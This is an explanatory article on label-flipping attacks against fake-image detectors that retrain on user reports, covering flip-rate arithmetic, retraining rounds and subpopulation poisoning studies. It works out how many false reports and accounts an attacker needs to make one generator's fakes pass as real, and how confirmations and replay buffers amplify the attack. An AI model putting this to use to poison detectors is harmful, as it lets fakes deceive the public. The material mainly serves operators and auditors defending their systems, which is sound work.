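# Label-flipping attacks on classifiers retrained on user reports, and why adversarial training does not stop them

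## How fake-image detectors learn from user reports

A fake-image detector is a classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into classes) that labels images "real" or "fake". "Fake" means that a generative model such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney produced or altered the image. Websites use detectors to enforce bans on AI imagery and to catch fake IDs and fake profiles. Sightengine's *AI-Generated Image Detection*, the documentation of one commercial detector, lists these uses. Some operators also let users report whether an image is real or fake, and use the reports to improve the next version of the detector. An attacker can abuse this by sending false reports, which change the labels attached to the images but not the images themselves.

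### From image to answer

A detector computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely an image is to be fake. Sightengine returns one overall score plus a separate score for each generator it supports. Hive, another vendor, returns a yes-or-no answer with a confidence score, according to NVIDIA's *ai-generated-image-detection*. The operator sets a threshold to turn the score into an answer. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) counts an image as AI-made if its score is at or above a threshold that the researchers chose using a validation set, a group of labelled images kept out of training. Raising the threshold means fewer real images are flagged as fake, but more fakes are missed.

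The score comes from training on labelled images. Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, used a common method for detecting fake faces. They took Xception, a network already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and replaced its last layer with one that has two outputs. They trained the new layer alone for three passes over the data, then the whole network for fifteen more, and kept the version that did best on the validation images. Their largest training set held about 472,000 real faces and 461,000 fake ones. Their detectors reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.99 on the kinds of fakes they were trained on.

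Accuracy does not show which kind of error a detector makes, so Cao and Gong also measured the true positive rate (the share of fake images that the detector classifies as fake) and the true negative rate (the share of real images that it classifies as real).

Each training image has a label, "real" or "fake", which affects training through the loss, a number that training tries to reduce. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, which Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) use for their detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. For an image with score $s$, the loss is $-\ln s$ if the label is "fake" and $-\ln(1-s)$ if the label is "real", whether or not the label is correct. If a fake image already scores 0.9 and is labeled "fake", the loss is about 0.11, and training has little left to correct. If the same image is labeled "real",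 the loss is about 2.30, and training pushes down its score and the scores of similar images.

### Why operators retrain

Detectors perform poorly on fakes from generators they were not trained on. Cao and Gong trained four detectors, each on the output of one face-manipulation method, and tested each on the other three methods. Accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.61, where random guessing gives 0.5. Almost all the errors were missed fakes. True positive rates ranged from 0.00 to 0.24, while true negative rates stayed at 0.97 or above. A detector trained on three of the methods together caught only 2% of the fakes made with the fourth.

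Those figures are out of date, and newer detectors do better, though very unevenly. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, retrained 11 detectors on the same data and tested them on 25 datasets. The best, SAFE, averaged 79.9% accuracy, with 96.8% on real images and 63.0% on fakes. It caught only 16.4% of the fakes that the researchers gathered from social networks and 8.5% of those from AI-art communities. The training images came from two old generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. An operator with newer data should expect better results, which is why operators retrain.

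The detector that Giakoumoglou and colleagues published in November 2026 shows how far a stronger base model gets. Across 33 generators absent from its training data it averages about 90% accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. On OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 it manages 76.3%, on GPT-Image-1.5 72.9%, and on FLUX.2 Klein 53.8%. (An older detector, DE-FAKE, gets 78.4% on FLUX.2 Klein, so the newest detector is not the best on every generator.)

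Detection fails differently on images from Adobe's Firefly. A randomly chosen Firefly image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one about 90% of the time, but accuracy is only 58.7% because the threshold is in the wrong place. An operator with some labelled Firefly images could fix this by moving the threshold. FLUX.2 Klein requires retraining the detector, because the detector's ranking of those images against real ones is close to chance.

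Fresh training data helps a great deal. In *OpenFake*, Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on an older dataset and on their own dataset, which includes images from recent generators, then tested both versions on images that had circulated on social media. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed fakes and false alarms. The version trained on the older data scored 0.08, and the version trained on the newer data scored 0.86.

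*SciFigDetect* (2026) reports a similar result for scientific figures. A detector trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana was 97.57% accurate on that generator's figures but only 28.40% accurate on GPT-made ones. Training on several generators brought the best average to 95.58%, but that average covers generators the detector had trained on and doesn't measure accuracy on new ones.

New image generators appear all the time. Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues counted over 3,000 user-made variants of Stable Diffusion alone in February 2024 (*An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*). No operator can collect samples from all of them. Members of the public encounter new fakes early and in large numbers, so they are a tempting source of training data. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, for instance, describes a detector whose makers refresh its training data through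 an open competition.

### One retraining round

A retraining round is one cycle of collecting reports, training on them and releasing the new detector. Suppose a photographer uploads her own picture of a street protest.

1. **Answer shown.** The picture scores 0.71 against a threshold of 0.5, and the site displays "fake".
2. **User disagrees.** She took the picture herself, so she presses the feedback button and chooses "real".
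3. **Report queued.** The operator's system stores the image with her answer, and perhaps the score and the time.
4. **Label assigned.** The operator, or a rule that the operator wrote, decides whether the image enters the training set and with which label.
5. **Model retrained.** The operator adds the newly labelled images to the older ones and trains again, either from scratch or from the current weights.
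6. **Model released.** The operator sets a threshold for the new detector and puts it in service. Its answers prompt the next batch of reports.

A false report enters at step 2 but does not affect users until step 6, perhaps weeks later. If the operator also draws validation images from the reports, the same false labels can distort the choice of threshold.

How much a user can gain by lying depends on step 4. In the most open design, the report becomes the label, so an image reported as "real" enters training as "real". The reporter then controls both which image enters and how it is labeled. In a reviewed design, the report only sends the image to a human, who assigns the label. The reporter still influences which images are reviewed, but a false label gets through only if the reviewer makes a mistake.

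In *image reporting made easier*, a 2026 thread on Adobe's forum, a community expert tells users of Adobe Stock, an image marketplace, to post the file numbers of mislabelled AI images for staff and volunteers to review. These complaints are about labels shown to buyers, and nothing in the thread connects them to training a detector.

People who review images by eye often misjudge them. Livernoche and colleagues showed 100 survey participants 24 images each, half of them real. Participants recognised about 49% of the fakes from Google's Imagen 3 and 68% of those from GPT Image 1, and they accepted only 72% of the real photographs as real. A trained reviewer with the original file and its history ought to do better, but an operator who relies on one person looking at a picture should expect a good share of false labels to get through.

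Some systems replace the reviewer with an automatic check. OpenFake Arena, a public platform built by Livernoche and colleagues, invites people to make fakes that fool a live detector. According to Mila's *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, any image that evades the detector is added to the data. Before that, software compares the image with the text prompt that supposedly produced it. This check catches images that don't match the prompt, but it may not catch a real photograph that does. Detectors tend to classify real photographs as real, so such a photograph could pass as a fake that evaded the detector.

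### The two directions of attack

Data poisoning means corrupting a model by tampering with its training data. Label flipping is data poisoning that changes the labels but not the images. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines it the same way. When the two possible labels are "real" and "fake", an attacker can label real images as fake or fake images as real.

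- **A fake reported as real.** If enough such labels get into training, the detector gives lower scores to fakes of that kind and lets them through. The true positive rate falls. Someone who runs fake profiles or spreads invented news pictures wants this.
- **A real image reported as fake.** The detector starts to flag genuine images, and the true negative rate falls. Someone who wants to discredit an authentic photograph, say of a crime or a protest, can then point to the detector's answer.

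A false report that an image is real is probably harder to spot than a false report that one is fake, because it would arrive among many true reports of the same kind. A photographer knows that her own picture is real, but few honest users can be sure that a stranger's picture is fake. Honest corrections should therefore be "this is real" more often than "this is fake", at least on services that often label real images as fake. IDMO's *Audit* summarises a test by the media-rating company NewsGuard in which three of five detection tools frequently mistook real images for fakes.

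An attacker can also supply false labels by agreeing with the detector. If the detector classifies a fake as real and the service accepts confirmations, the attacker can press "correct". If the operator trains on confirmations, the fake enters the training data labeled as real. An audit of only the disputed answers would miss it.

Label flipping is easy to confuse with two other attacks. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies it. The usual defence, adversarial training, trains the model on such inputs and keeps each label as given. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted through the training data, so that the model gives the attacker's answer whenever the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Cao and Gong used a tiny chessboard in the corner of the picture as the trigger.

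### What detection services disclose

Several services document that they take corrections on AI-image answers. They disclose much less about what happens to those corrections afterwards.

Sightengine's *Feedback Loop* comes closest to describing the open design. A customer submits an image, the name of the model and the class they expected. For the AI-image model, that class is either "ai" or "not-ai". Sightengine says it uses submitted images to improve its models "on a continuous basis", but does not say whether the submitted class becomes the training label or whether anyone checks it before training.

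Resemble AI's *Detection Feedback* describes a service that handles images, audio, video and text. Users can mark a verdict "correct" or choose from corrections that include "should_be_authentic" and "should_be_ai_generated", one for each direction of attack. Resemble AI stores each answer with a snapshot of the original verdict and score so that the data remains usable for later training. It warns users that picking too strong a correction "teaches the model" the wrong lesson, which suggests that a user's choice can reach training largely unchanged. As safeguards, Resemble AI allows each user one answer per image, keeps an internal review state for each answer, and records where the answer came from so that it can weight one-click reactions and considered reviews differently. It does not disclose when retraining happens, what the review involves or how the weights work.

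That source field matters for an audit. Both companies require an account, so they know which customer sent a report. But the customer may be passing along clicks from its own users, in which case the detection company doesn't know who lied.

WasItAI, a detector aimed at the general public, asks users to report wrong results. In *Improving AI image detector, One Report at a Time*, the company says that it takes these cases into account when improving the detector, and that many came from artists and photographers whose real images had been flagged as AI-generated. It does not explain how a report affects training. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* states that Google's detection service does not store or retain the images it processes.

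Sightengine, Resemble AI and WasItAI do not say what share of their training labels comes from users, how often they retrain, or whether a person verifies a reported label before it is used for training, which are the first facts an auditor would want. Retraining on corrections is common elsewhere in computer vision. Roboflow, in *Detections feedback in Vision Events*, tells operators to mark results as correct, incorrect or inconclusive and then send the bad ones into retraining, but there the feedback comes from the operator's own reviewers.

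Cao and Gong describe a scenario in which an operator crowdsources training faces from social media users and the attacker poses as some of those users. They present it as a threat model and tested poisoning on public datasets. They cite no case against a deployed fake-image detector, and none appears on the feedback pages of Sightengine, Resemble AI and WasItAI, although mail providers have recorded abuse of their spam reports. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. A detector poisoned with fakes marked "real" starts to miss fakes, but so does an unpoisoned detector when a new generator comes out. An operator who never goes back to check the reported labels would have trouble telling which was the cause.

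## How many false labels an attacker can get into training

The harm from false reports depends on the flip rate, the share of labels that are false. An operator can calculate this rate for the whole training set, for the reports from one round, or for a single group of images, such as the output of one generator. In the example below, the group's rate is about 400 times the rate for the whole set, and the group's rate determines whether the attack works.

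### Counting false labels

Suppose a detector has a trusted set of 1,000,000 training images, whose labels the operator verified without relying on user reports. In one retraining round, the operator adds 20,000 user reports and takes each report as the label. An attacker with 400 accounts sends five false reports from each, 2,000 in all, marking fakes from a single new generator as real. The trusted set contains nothing from that generator, and honest users have reported 500 of its images. Assume for now that honest users are always right.

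| Group of labels | False labels | All labels | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 2,000 | 1,020,000 | 0.2% |
| This round's reports | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| Images from the new generator | 2,000 | 2,500 | 80% |

Five reports per account looks like ordinary use, so a cap on reports per account would have to be very tight to stop this.

A group with $F$ false labels and $H$ correct ones has a flip rate of $F/(F+H)$. To outnumber 500 honest labels, the attacker needs 501 false ones, which 101 accounts could send. Doubling the million trusted images would not change the flip rate, because none of them came from the new generator. If the attacker sends 2,000 false labels, the flip rate is 80%, and adding 2,000 verified images from the new generator would lower it to 44%. An operator with access to the generator can make those images itself and know that they are fake.

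The operator doesn't know which reports are false and has to estimate the rate by checking a sample. The number of false labels found depends heavily on where the sample comes from. A random 1,000 images from the whole training set would include about two of the attacker's labels, a random 1,000 from the round's reports about 100, and a random 100 from the new generator about 80. It therefore makes sense to sample the reports separately from the trusted images, and to group them by generator if it is known, or otherwise by upload source, week or visual similarity. Checking 200 labels in a group where 10% are false gives an estimate within about four percentage points of the true rate, 19 times out of 20.

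The operator should also count how often the model trains on each image. If half of every training batch comes from user reports, 5% of the labels the model trains on are false, even though false labels make up only 0.2% of the stored data.

### When false labels change the answer

Take a group of images that the detector cannot tell apart, and let $h$ be the true probability that an image in the group is fake. With enough data, the detector's score for these images approaches the share of them labeled "fake". Assume a threshold of 0.5.

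First suppose that the flips are symmetric, so that each label is false with probability $r$ whether the image is real or fake. The share labelled "fake" consists of the fakes that kept their label and the real images that lost theirs:

$$h(1-r) + (1-h)r = h(1-2r) + r$$

Subtracting one half gives $(1-2r)(h-\tfrac{1}{2})$. When $r$ is below one half, the first factor is positive, so the score stays on the same side of the threshold as $h$. The detector becomes less confident but gives the same answers. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) states the same limit of one half for two classes.

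An attacker who wants fakes to pass has no reason to flip labels in both directions. If only fakes change label, at rate $a$, the share labelled "fake" is $(1-a)h$. This drops below one half once

$$a > 1 - \frac{1}{2h}$$

| True probability of being fake, $h$ | Share of fakes the attacker must flip |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9% |
| 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 44% |
| 1.00 | 50% |

Images that are already hard for the detector to classify need the fewest flips, and these often include fakes from a new generator. By the same arithmetic, an attacker can also turn a group of images with $h = 0.3$ "fake" by flipping the labels on about 29% of its real images.

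Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, give a formula that covers both cases. If real images are mislabelled "fake" at rate $b$, the share of all images labelled "fake" is $(1-a-b)h + b$. They point out that unequal rates bias what a model learns, but equal rates do not, under mild conditions.

Their formula gives an operator another way to estimate the flip rate. The operator trains a separate model on the reports alone, then runs it on images from the same group that are certainly fake or certainly real. The model's average score should be close to $1-a$ on the fake images and $b$ on the real ones. Poyiadzi and colleagues based their own statistical test on images that experts cannot classify either way, so that $h$ is 0.5. A score away from 0.5 on such an image suggests that one direction of flip is more common than the other.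 They designed the test for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and acknowledge that suitable images may be hard to find.

If the attacker flipped the same share of fakes from every generator, the operator could repair the detector by lowering its threshold. At $a = 0.3$, every score would shrink to 70% of its former value, and a threshold of 0.35 would restore the old answers. But in the example, scores shrink only for the new generator. An image from it that should score 1.0 now scores 0.2, and a threshold low enough to catch it would flag many real photographs.

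For this reason, theoretical work on false labels often limits their rates at every input, not just on average. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires $a + b$ to be below 1 for every input, so that a label always carries some information about the truth. The example meets that condition, since $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0. A method given both rates could still recover the right answer, but a model trained in the ordinary way would classify the images as real.

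In experiments on artificial data, the placement of false labels also mattered more than their number. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, trained a small neural network on points scattered in up to ten clusters, some of them overlapping. When they spread the flips evenly, accuracy held up until the flip rate reached a tipping point, which in theory is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. When they concentrated the flips on points far from any boundary between classes, accuracy fell significantly at flip rates of 10% and 20%. These flips create a new boundary around a pocket of points that used to be easy to classify. Obvious fakes from one generator could form such a pocket.

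A low overall flip rate limits the damage to overall accuracy. If a detector fits its training labels as well as any detector could, and is tested on images mixed in the same proportions as its training data, each percentage point of false labels can lower its accuracy by at most two points. This is because one false label can hide one of that detector's errors and add one apparent error to a more accurate detector's count. In the example, the limit is 0.4 points. An operator who watched only overall accuracy might notice nothing while the detector missed nearly all images from the new generator.

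These calculations assume plenty of data and a detector that learns the label shares exactly. Guarantees for networks trained on limited data are weaker. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* cites one such guarantee for a network with a single hidden layer, stopped early in training. With two classes, it holds only up to a flip rate of one quarter. Measurements on image classifiers are a better guide to how a large network behaves.

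### Honest mistakes

Honest users also send false labels. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, report some of the best recent scores. Between August 2025 and January 2026 they showed 1,664 people 20 portraits each, a mix of real photographs and images made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%. People on phones did 3.65 points worse than people on computers. Among phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age, or some 18 points between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old.

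Other studies found much lower scores. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54%, only slightly better than guessing, on pictures chosen to be difficult. In the OpenFake survey, people recognised only about half of the fakes from Imagen 3, one of the two generators Kim and Kim used. Portraits may be easier to judge than other pictures.

Error also varies by generator, and faces from newer generators are not always harder to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before participants had any training, their accuracy on single images was about 57% for StyleGAN2 (2020), 65% for StyleGAN3 (2021), 75% to 82% for GPT-5, and 88% to 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose faces tend to look too perfect.

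Teaching users to spot fake images can make them less accurate. After a general lesson, accuracy in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 group dropped from 88.0% to 81.2% because people called more of the real photographs fake. A lesson about that specific generator raised accuracy.

All of these averages combine errors on real images with errors on fakes, and the two error rates can be very different. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), ordinary participants recognised only 30% to 31% of StyleGAN3 fakes, while people with exceptional face-recognition skills recognised 41%.

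The results in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* are worse still. Participants identified 20% of ChatGPT-made faces as synthetic and 62% of real photographs as real. In the formula above, $a$ is 0.80 and $b$ is 0.38, so $a + b > 1$. A detector trained only on these answers would give the fakes a score of about 0.20 and the real photographs about 0.38, so even without an attacker it would rate the real photographs as more likely to be fake.

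User reports are probably more accurate than this on average, because users choose what to report, whereas participants in these studies had to judge every picture. A photographer reporting her own picture also knows its correct label, so the studies are more relevant to reports about strangers' pictures. An operator can measure its own users' error by showing them some images with known labels among the rest and recording what they report.

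Honest error makes the attack cheaper. If honest users mislabel a share $e$ of the generator's fakes, the flip rate in that group becomes

$$\frac{F + eH}{F + H}$$

and false labels are in the majority once $F$ exceeds $H(1-2e)$. With 500 honest reports and five false reports per account:

| Honest error on these fakes, $e$ | False labels the attacker needs | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | just over 500 | about 100 |
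| 15% | just over 350 | about 70 |
| 30% | just over 200 | about 40 |
| over 50% | none | none |

Honest mistakes also hide the attack from an audit. If 15% of the 18,000 honest reports in the round are wrong, they contribute 2,700 false labels, more than the attacker's 2,000. An audit of all 20,000 reports would find that 23.5% are false. Without figures from earlier rounds, the operator could easily attribute all of the false reports to confused users.

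### How false labels build up over rounds

What happens to a false label after its first round depends on how the operator retrains.

**Training from scratch.** Suppose the operator keeps every report and trains a new model on all of them each round. The attacker sends the 2,000 false labels once, and 500 correct reports about the generator arrive in every round. The flip rate for the generator starts at 80%, falls to 67% in the second round and reaches 50% in the fourth. With monthly retraining, the correct reports would not outnumber the false labels from a single January burst until May. If the attacker repeats the burst every month, the rate stays at 80%, but after twelve months the false labels would still make up only 1.9% of the whole training set. An advantage of training from scratch is that once the operator finds and deletes the false labels, the next model is free of them.

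An operator who updates the current model starts from its existing weights and trains only on new reports. The update doesn't include the million trusted images, so the flip rate is 10% instead of 0.2%. Deleting a false label later doesn't undo what the model learned from it. The operator has to restore a version from before the attack, which requires keeping old versions and knowing when the attack began.

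A model trained only on new data tends to forget the old. Many systems therefore keep a sample of earlier examples, called a replay buffer, and mix it into each update. This preserves old knowledge with little extra computation, but if a false label gets into the buffer, the model trains on it again in later rounds.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on network traffic. The classifier sorts records into normal traffic and seven kinds of attack, and it learned these eight classes two at a time. On clean data, training on everything at once gave an accuracy of 0.9997. Updating without a buffer gave 0.0052, because the model forgot all but the last two classes. Adding a buffer with 10% of the earlier data brought accuracy back to 0.9994.

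Forgetting was milder when every stage included normal traffic, and updating without a buffer ended at 0.7707. This setup is closer to that of a fake-image detector, which would normally receive new real photographs in every round.

Ariffin and colleagues then flipped the labels in the buffer, using the harsher setup in which normal traffic appears only in the first stage. They tested buffers holding 1%, 5% and 10% of each class's training data. In all three cases, they changed the label of every stored record to a random wrong class, so the flip rate inside the buffer was 100%. Accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053 with the smallest buffer and 0.0052 with the other two.

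That is as bad as having no buffer. It also matches the share of test records that belonged to the last two classes, 1,181 out of 227,723. A fully corrupted buffer of any size failed to protect what the model had learned earlier.

The experiment provides little evidence about user reports, though, because the attacker could rewrite the stored data directly, which someone pressing a feedback button cannot do. The researchers didn't test a buffer with only some false labels, so their result doesn't show what share of false labels would be safe. They also note that anyone monitoring accuracy would spot such a collapse at once.

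A user who can only send reports might still benefit from how the operator fills the buffer. Suppose it holds 500 images from each of 20 generators, so that rare generators don't disappear. If the operator draws the new generator's 500 images at random from the reports in the example, about 400 of them will have false labels. These make up 4% of the buffer, 20 times their share of the full training set, and the classifier trains on them again in every update until the operator replaces them.

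Slow poisoning can also go unnoticed until accuracy suddenly drops. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on clean data for 40 passes, then poisoned it for two more while keeping its accuracy near 82%. One more update on an ordinary batch of images cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. The poisoned data made up only 4.76% of everything the model had trained on.

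That attacker had far more power than a user sending reports, because it could tamper directly with the updates that devices sent to a shared model. When Pang and colleagues let the attacker alter only the training images, the largest average drop from a single update was about 12 points, from 81.34% to 69.35%. With 10% of the images altered, it was about 6 points. The attacker could still see the model's current state, and it changed pixels rather than labels. The attack also relies on the order in which the model receives its data, and an operator can remove that order by training from scratch on shuffled data.

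*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) argues for measuring an attack by time as well as by the number of false labels, because one person can pose as many users. Its two measures are how long before the end of data collection the attack began and how long it lasted. Both depend on timestamps that the attacker cannot set, such as the time the operator's server receives a report, rather than a date stored inside an image file.

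Discarding old data shortens the time false labels stay in the training set. To measure the effect on accuracy, Wang and Feizi simulated monthly retraining on news headlines in 41 categories. A model trained on only the latest month was 54.09% accurate, slightly better than the 53.15% of one trained on the latest twelve. The effect varied widely between categories. The shorter period raised accuracy from 25.56% to 59.00% for world news but lowered it from 62.26% to 52.30% for travel. An operator would need to check the effect for each generator before discarding old reports.

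Wang and Feizi also tried training a separate model each month and letting the latest 24 vote. An attack confined to one month then affects only one vote. If each model were trained on the latest twelve months, the same attack could affect twelve votes. They proved that, with one month of data per model, the predictions for a sizable share of the test headlines would stay the same under any attack lasting up to six to nine months. Voting would help less with a new image generator, because most of the 24 models would not have been trained on its output and might outvote the only model trained to recognise it.

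### How a skewed detector changes the next reports

Users often give feedback on an answer the detector has already shown them. PDFRate, a service that checks PDF files for malware, asked its users to confirm or reject its result. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) gives PDFRate as an example of a system that a malicious user could gradually poison with wrong feedback. If the detector's answers change, honest users' feedback changes too, and this can add more false labels to the training data.

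Suppose users see 10,000 fakes from one generator each month. They press "correct" on 3% of the answers, whether or not the answer is right. When the detector calls a fake "real", 2% of the time someone notices and disputes it. Before the attack the detector catches 60% of these fakes, and afterwards it catches 20%. (The percentages are invented, but an operator could find the real ones in its logs.)

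| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Fakes missed | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Correct labels from confirmed "fake" answers | 180 | 60 |
| Correct labels from disputed "real" answers | 80 | 160 |
| False labels from confirmed "real" answers | 120 | 240 |
| Flip rate among these reports | 32% | 52% |

Even after the attacker stops sending reports, most new labels for this generator are false, because honest users who trust the detector now submit them.

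An operator who trains only on disputes would see the opposite. The false labels in the table all come from confirmations, so they would disappear, and the number of honest corrections would double from 80 to 160 as the detector got worse. An attacker would have to keep sending false reports to stop the detector from recovering. Real users would also dispute some correct answers by mistake, so the recovery would be slower than these numbers suggest.

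Hiding images that the detector flags as fake raises the flip rate if the operator still accepts confirmations, because users never see the fakes it has caught and so cannot confirm them. In the table, this removes the 180 correct labels before the attack and the 60 after it, leaving a flip rate of 60% in both months.

False reports that real photographs are fake should be harder to sustain than false reports that fakes are real. When a poisoned detector starts to call genuine pictures fake, the people who took them know it is wrong and have a reason to complain. A fake that passes as real has no photographer to complain, and the person who uploaded it may be the attacker.

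## What flipped labels do to a trained detector

Cao and Gong made the most direct measurement of how flipped labels affect a fake-image detector. With about a quarter of its training labels wrong, their detector lost only four points of accuracy. In another experiment, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, false labels on 0.5% to 0.6% of the training set lowered a classifier's accuracy on one kind of picture by 74 points. Cao and Gong's flips were random, while the other experiment used chosen flips, which an attacker places where they do the most damage.

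### Random flips on a face detector

Cao and Gong flipped some of the labels in their largest training set, about 933,000 faces, in both directions and trained the Xception detector described earlier on the result. They tested it on about 186,000 faces whose labels they had not flipped. They do not say how they chose which labels to flip, but presumably they chose at random.

The detector's accuracy started at 0.96 and fell by 0.04 with about 25% of the labels flipped and by 0.07 with 37.5% flipped (some 350,000 labels). At 50%, the detector called every test face real, for a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1. Cao and Gong conclude that an attacker would have to flip a large share of the labels, more than about 40%. At five reports per account, even the 25% attack would need more than 46,000 accounts.

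They suspect that redundancy protects the detector, which can still learn the difference as long as correctly labelled faces sufficiently outnumber mislabelled ones. This agrees with the arithmetic for symmetric flips in the previous section, where the tipping point is one half.

Cao and Gong's data was unusually redundant, though, because the faces were video frames. Four of the five datasets they combined came from FaceForensics++, a public collection in which 720 real training videos supplied about 367,000 faces, or about 510 per video. They drew a quarter of the faces from each dataset, so a mislabelled frame had a hundred or more near-copies in the training set, most of them correctly labelled. Pictures that users report will rarely have so many near-copies.

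The detector also benefited from clean validation data. Cao and Gong describe flipping only the training labels, so they chose the best version of the detector using validation faces with unflipped labels. An operator who draws validation images from user reports would lack that protection.

According to the paper, the collapse at 50% happened because the training set held slightly more real faces than fake ones, so the detector learned to answer "real" every time. If the flips were random, this can't be quite right, because flipping half of each class leaves about 466,500 faces under each label, and the labels then give the detector nothing to learn. The validation set also held slightly more real faces (89,000 against 87,000), so using it to pick the best version of the detector could have favoured one that always answers "real".

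Cao and Gong describe a scenario in which an attacker poses as ordinary users. Such an attacker would probably concentrate on fakes from one generation method, whereas their experiment flipped labels in both directions across the whole dataset.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer detector.

### A few hundred flips against one picture

Russell (2021) used far fewer flips to target a single fake. Murphy (2024) describes the attack in *Investigating Robustness of Deepfake Detectors under Feature Collision Data Poisoning Attacks*, a University of Edinburgh dissertation. Russell used two face detectors, Xception-Face and the more compact Meso-Face, and trained each on one generation method at a time. The fakes in FaceForensics++ transfer one person's face onto another's. To get a particular fake accepted as real, Russell flipped the labels to "real" on training fakes made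 from the matching source face.

According to Murphy, 50 to 250 such flips were enough to show that the detectors were vulnerable. If Russell's training sets were about as large as Cao and Gong's single-method sets, 250 flips would be less than 0.04% of the labels. Murphy's account is evidence that the attack can work, but it gives no success rates.

Murphy's own attack kept the labels correct and slightly altered up to 50 images. When Murphy trained the whole network, the average probability that the detector assigned to the target fake being real changed by less than 0.01. When Murphy trained only the last layer, that probability rose from 0.31 to 0.37 on one detector, with a standard error of 0.03 on the increase. Russell used more poisoned images, so the two results don't prove that false labels are more effective than altered images.

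Murphy considers the attack with correct labels more realistic, because Russell's attacker needs control over labelling. But on a service that turns reports directly into labels, every user has some of that control.

### Chosen flips against one kind of picture

Much early work on poisoning concerned support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes with as wide a gap as possible. The training points near the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine where it goes, so an attacker who can identify those points can shift it with fewer changes than random tampering would need. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published an attack on these classifiers in 2012, and Xiao and colleagues studied them under deliberately false labels in 2015. Zhao and colleagues cite work on spam filters in which relabeling a small fraction of spam as "legitimate" significantly reduced detection.

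Many early attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) contrasts that goal with two others: getting one known input misclassified, as Russell did, and raising the error rate on a defined group of inputs. The group attack suits someone who wants a generator's images to get past the detector, since that person doesn't know in advance which images people will upload.

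Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced this form of the group attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). They note that attacks on overall accuracy can require control of 10% or 20% of the training data. Their attack needs far less and works in three steps.

1. The attacker collects images similar to the operator's and trains a classifier on them.
2. The attacker sorts these images into 100 clusters, using the feature vectors from the classifier's last layer, so that images the classifier treats alike end up together.
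3. The attacker takes images from one cluster, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the operator's training data.

The attacker never sees the operator's data or the trained model, and adds new images instead of relabelling stored ones. A user who uploads an image with a false report is in the same position.

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as truck, deer and cat. They took VGG-16, a network already trained on other photographs, and trained all its layers further on 25,000 of the images. Without an attack, it was 86.3% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on new images from the attacked cluster.

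| False labels per correct label in the cluster | Flip rate in the cluster | Worst cluster | Average of worst five | Average of worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 42.6 | 29.4 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 73.8 | 61.6 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 67% | 74.2 | 62.7 | 51.1 |

When false and correct labels were equal in number, the attack on the worst cluster required roughly 125 to 145 false labels. Attacks of that strength on the worst five clusters lowered accuracy on all other images by an average of 1.3 points.

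Accuracy fell more gradually in these results than the 50% tipping point in the previous section implies. A flip rate of 33% already lowered accuracy on the worst cluster by 43 points, while at 67% no cluster fell to zero accuracy. Images in a real cluster differ, so the predicted label changes at low flip rates for some and never changes for others. An operator should not assume that a flip rate below 50% is safe.

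The attack also worked when Jagielski and colleagues trained the same kind of network to classify gender from 7,000 photographs of faces. With 29 false labels, accuracy on the worst-hit cluster fell by 50 percentage points. This figure is rough because the 6,054 test faces averaged only about 60 per cluster.

An attack on a particular generator would probably do less damage than the table shows, because the table lists the clusters that suffered most, out of 100. An attacker with no particular target can use a private copy of the classifier to find a weak cluster, but one who needs a certain generator's images to pass has to attack that group even if it isn't weak. On a face classifier with only its last layer retrained, groups defined by age and race lost less than clusters did. With two false labels per correct one, the worst five groups lost 19 points on average, compared with 34 for the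 worst five clusters. The attacker's knowledge also mattered. When Jagielski and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network from the operator's, the worst five lost only about 16 points.

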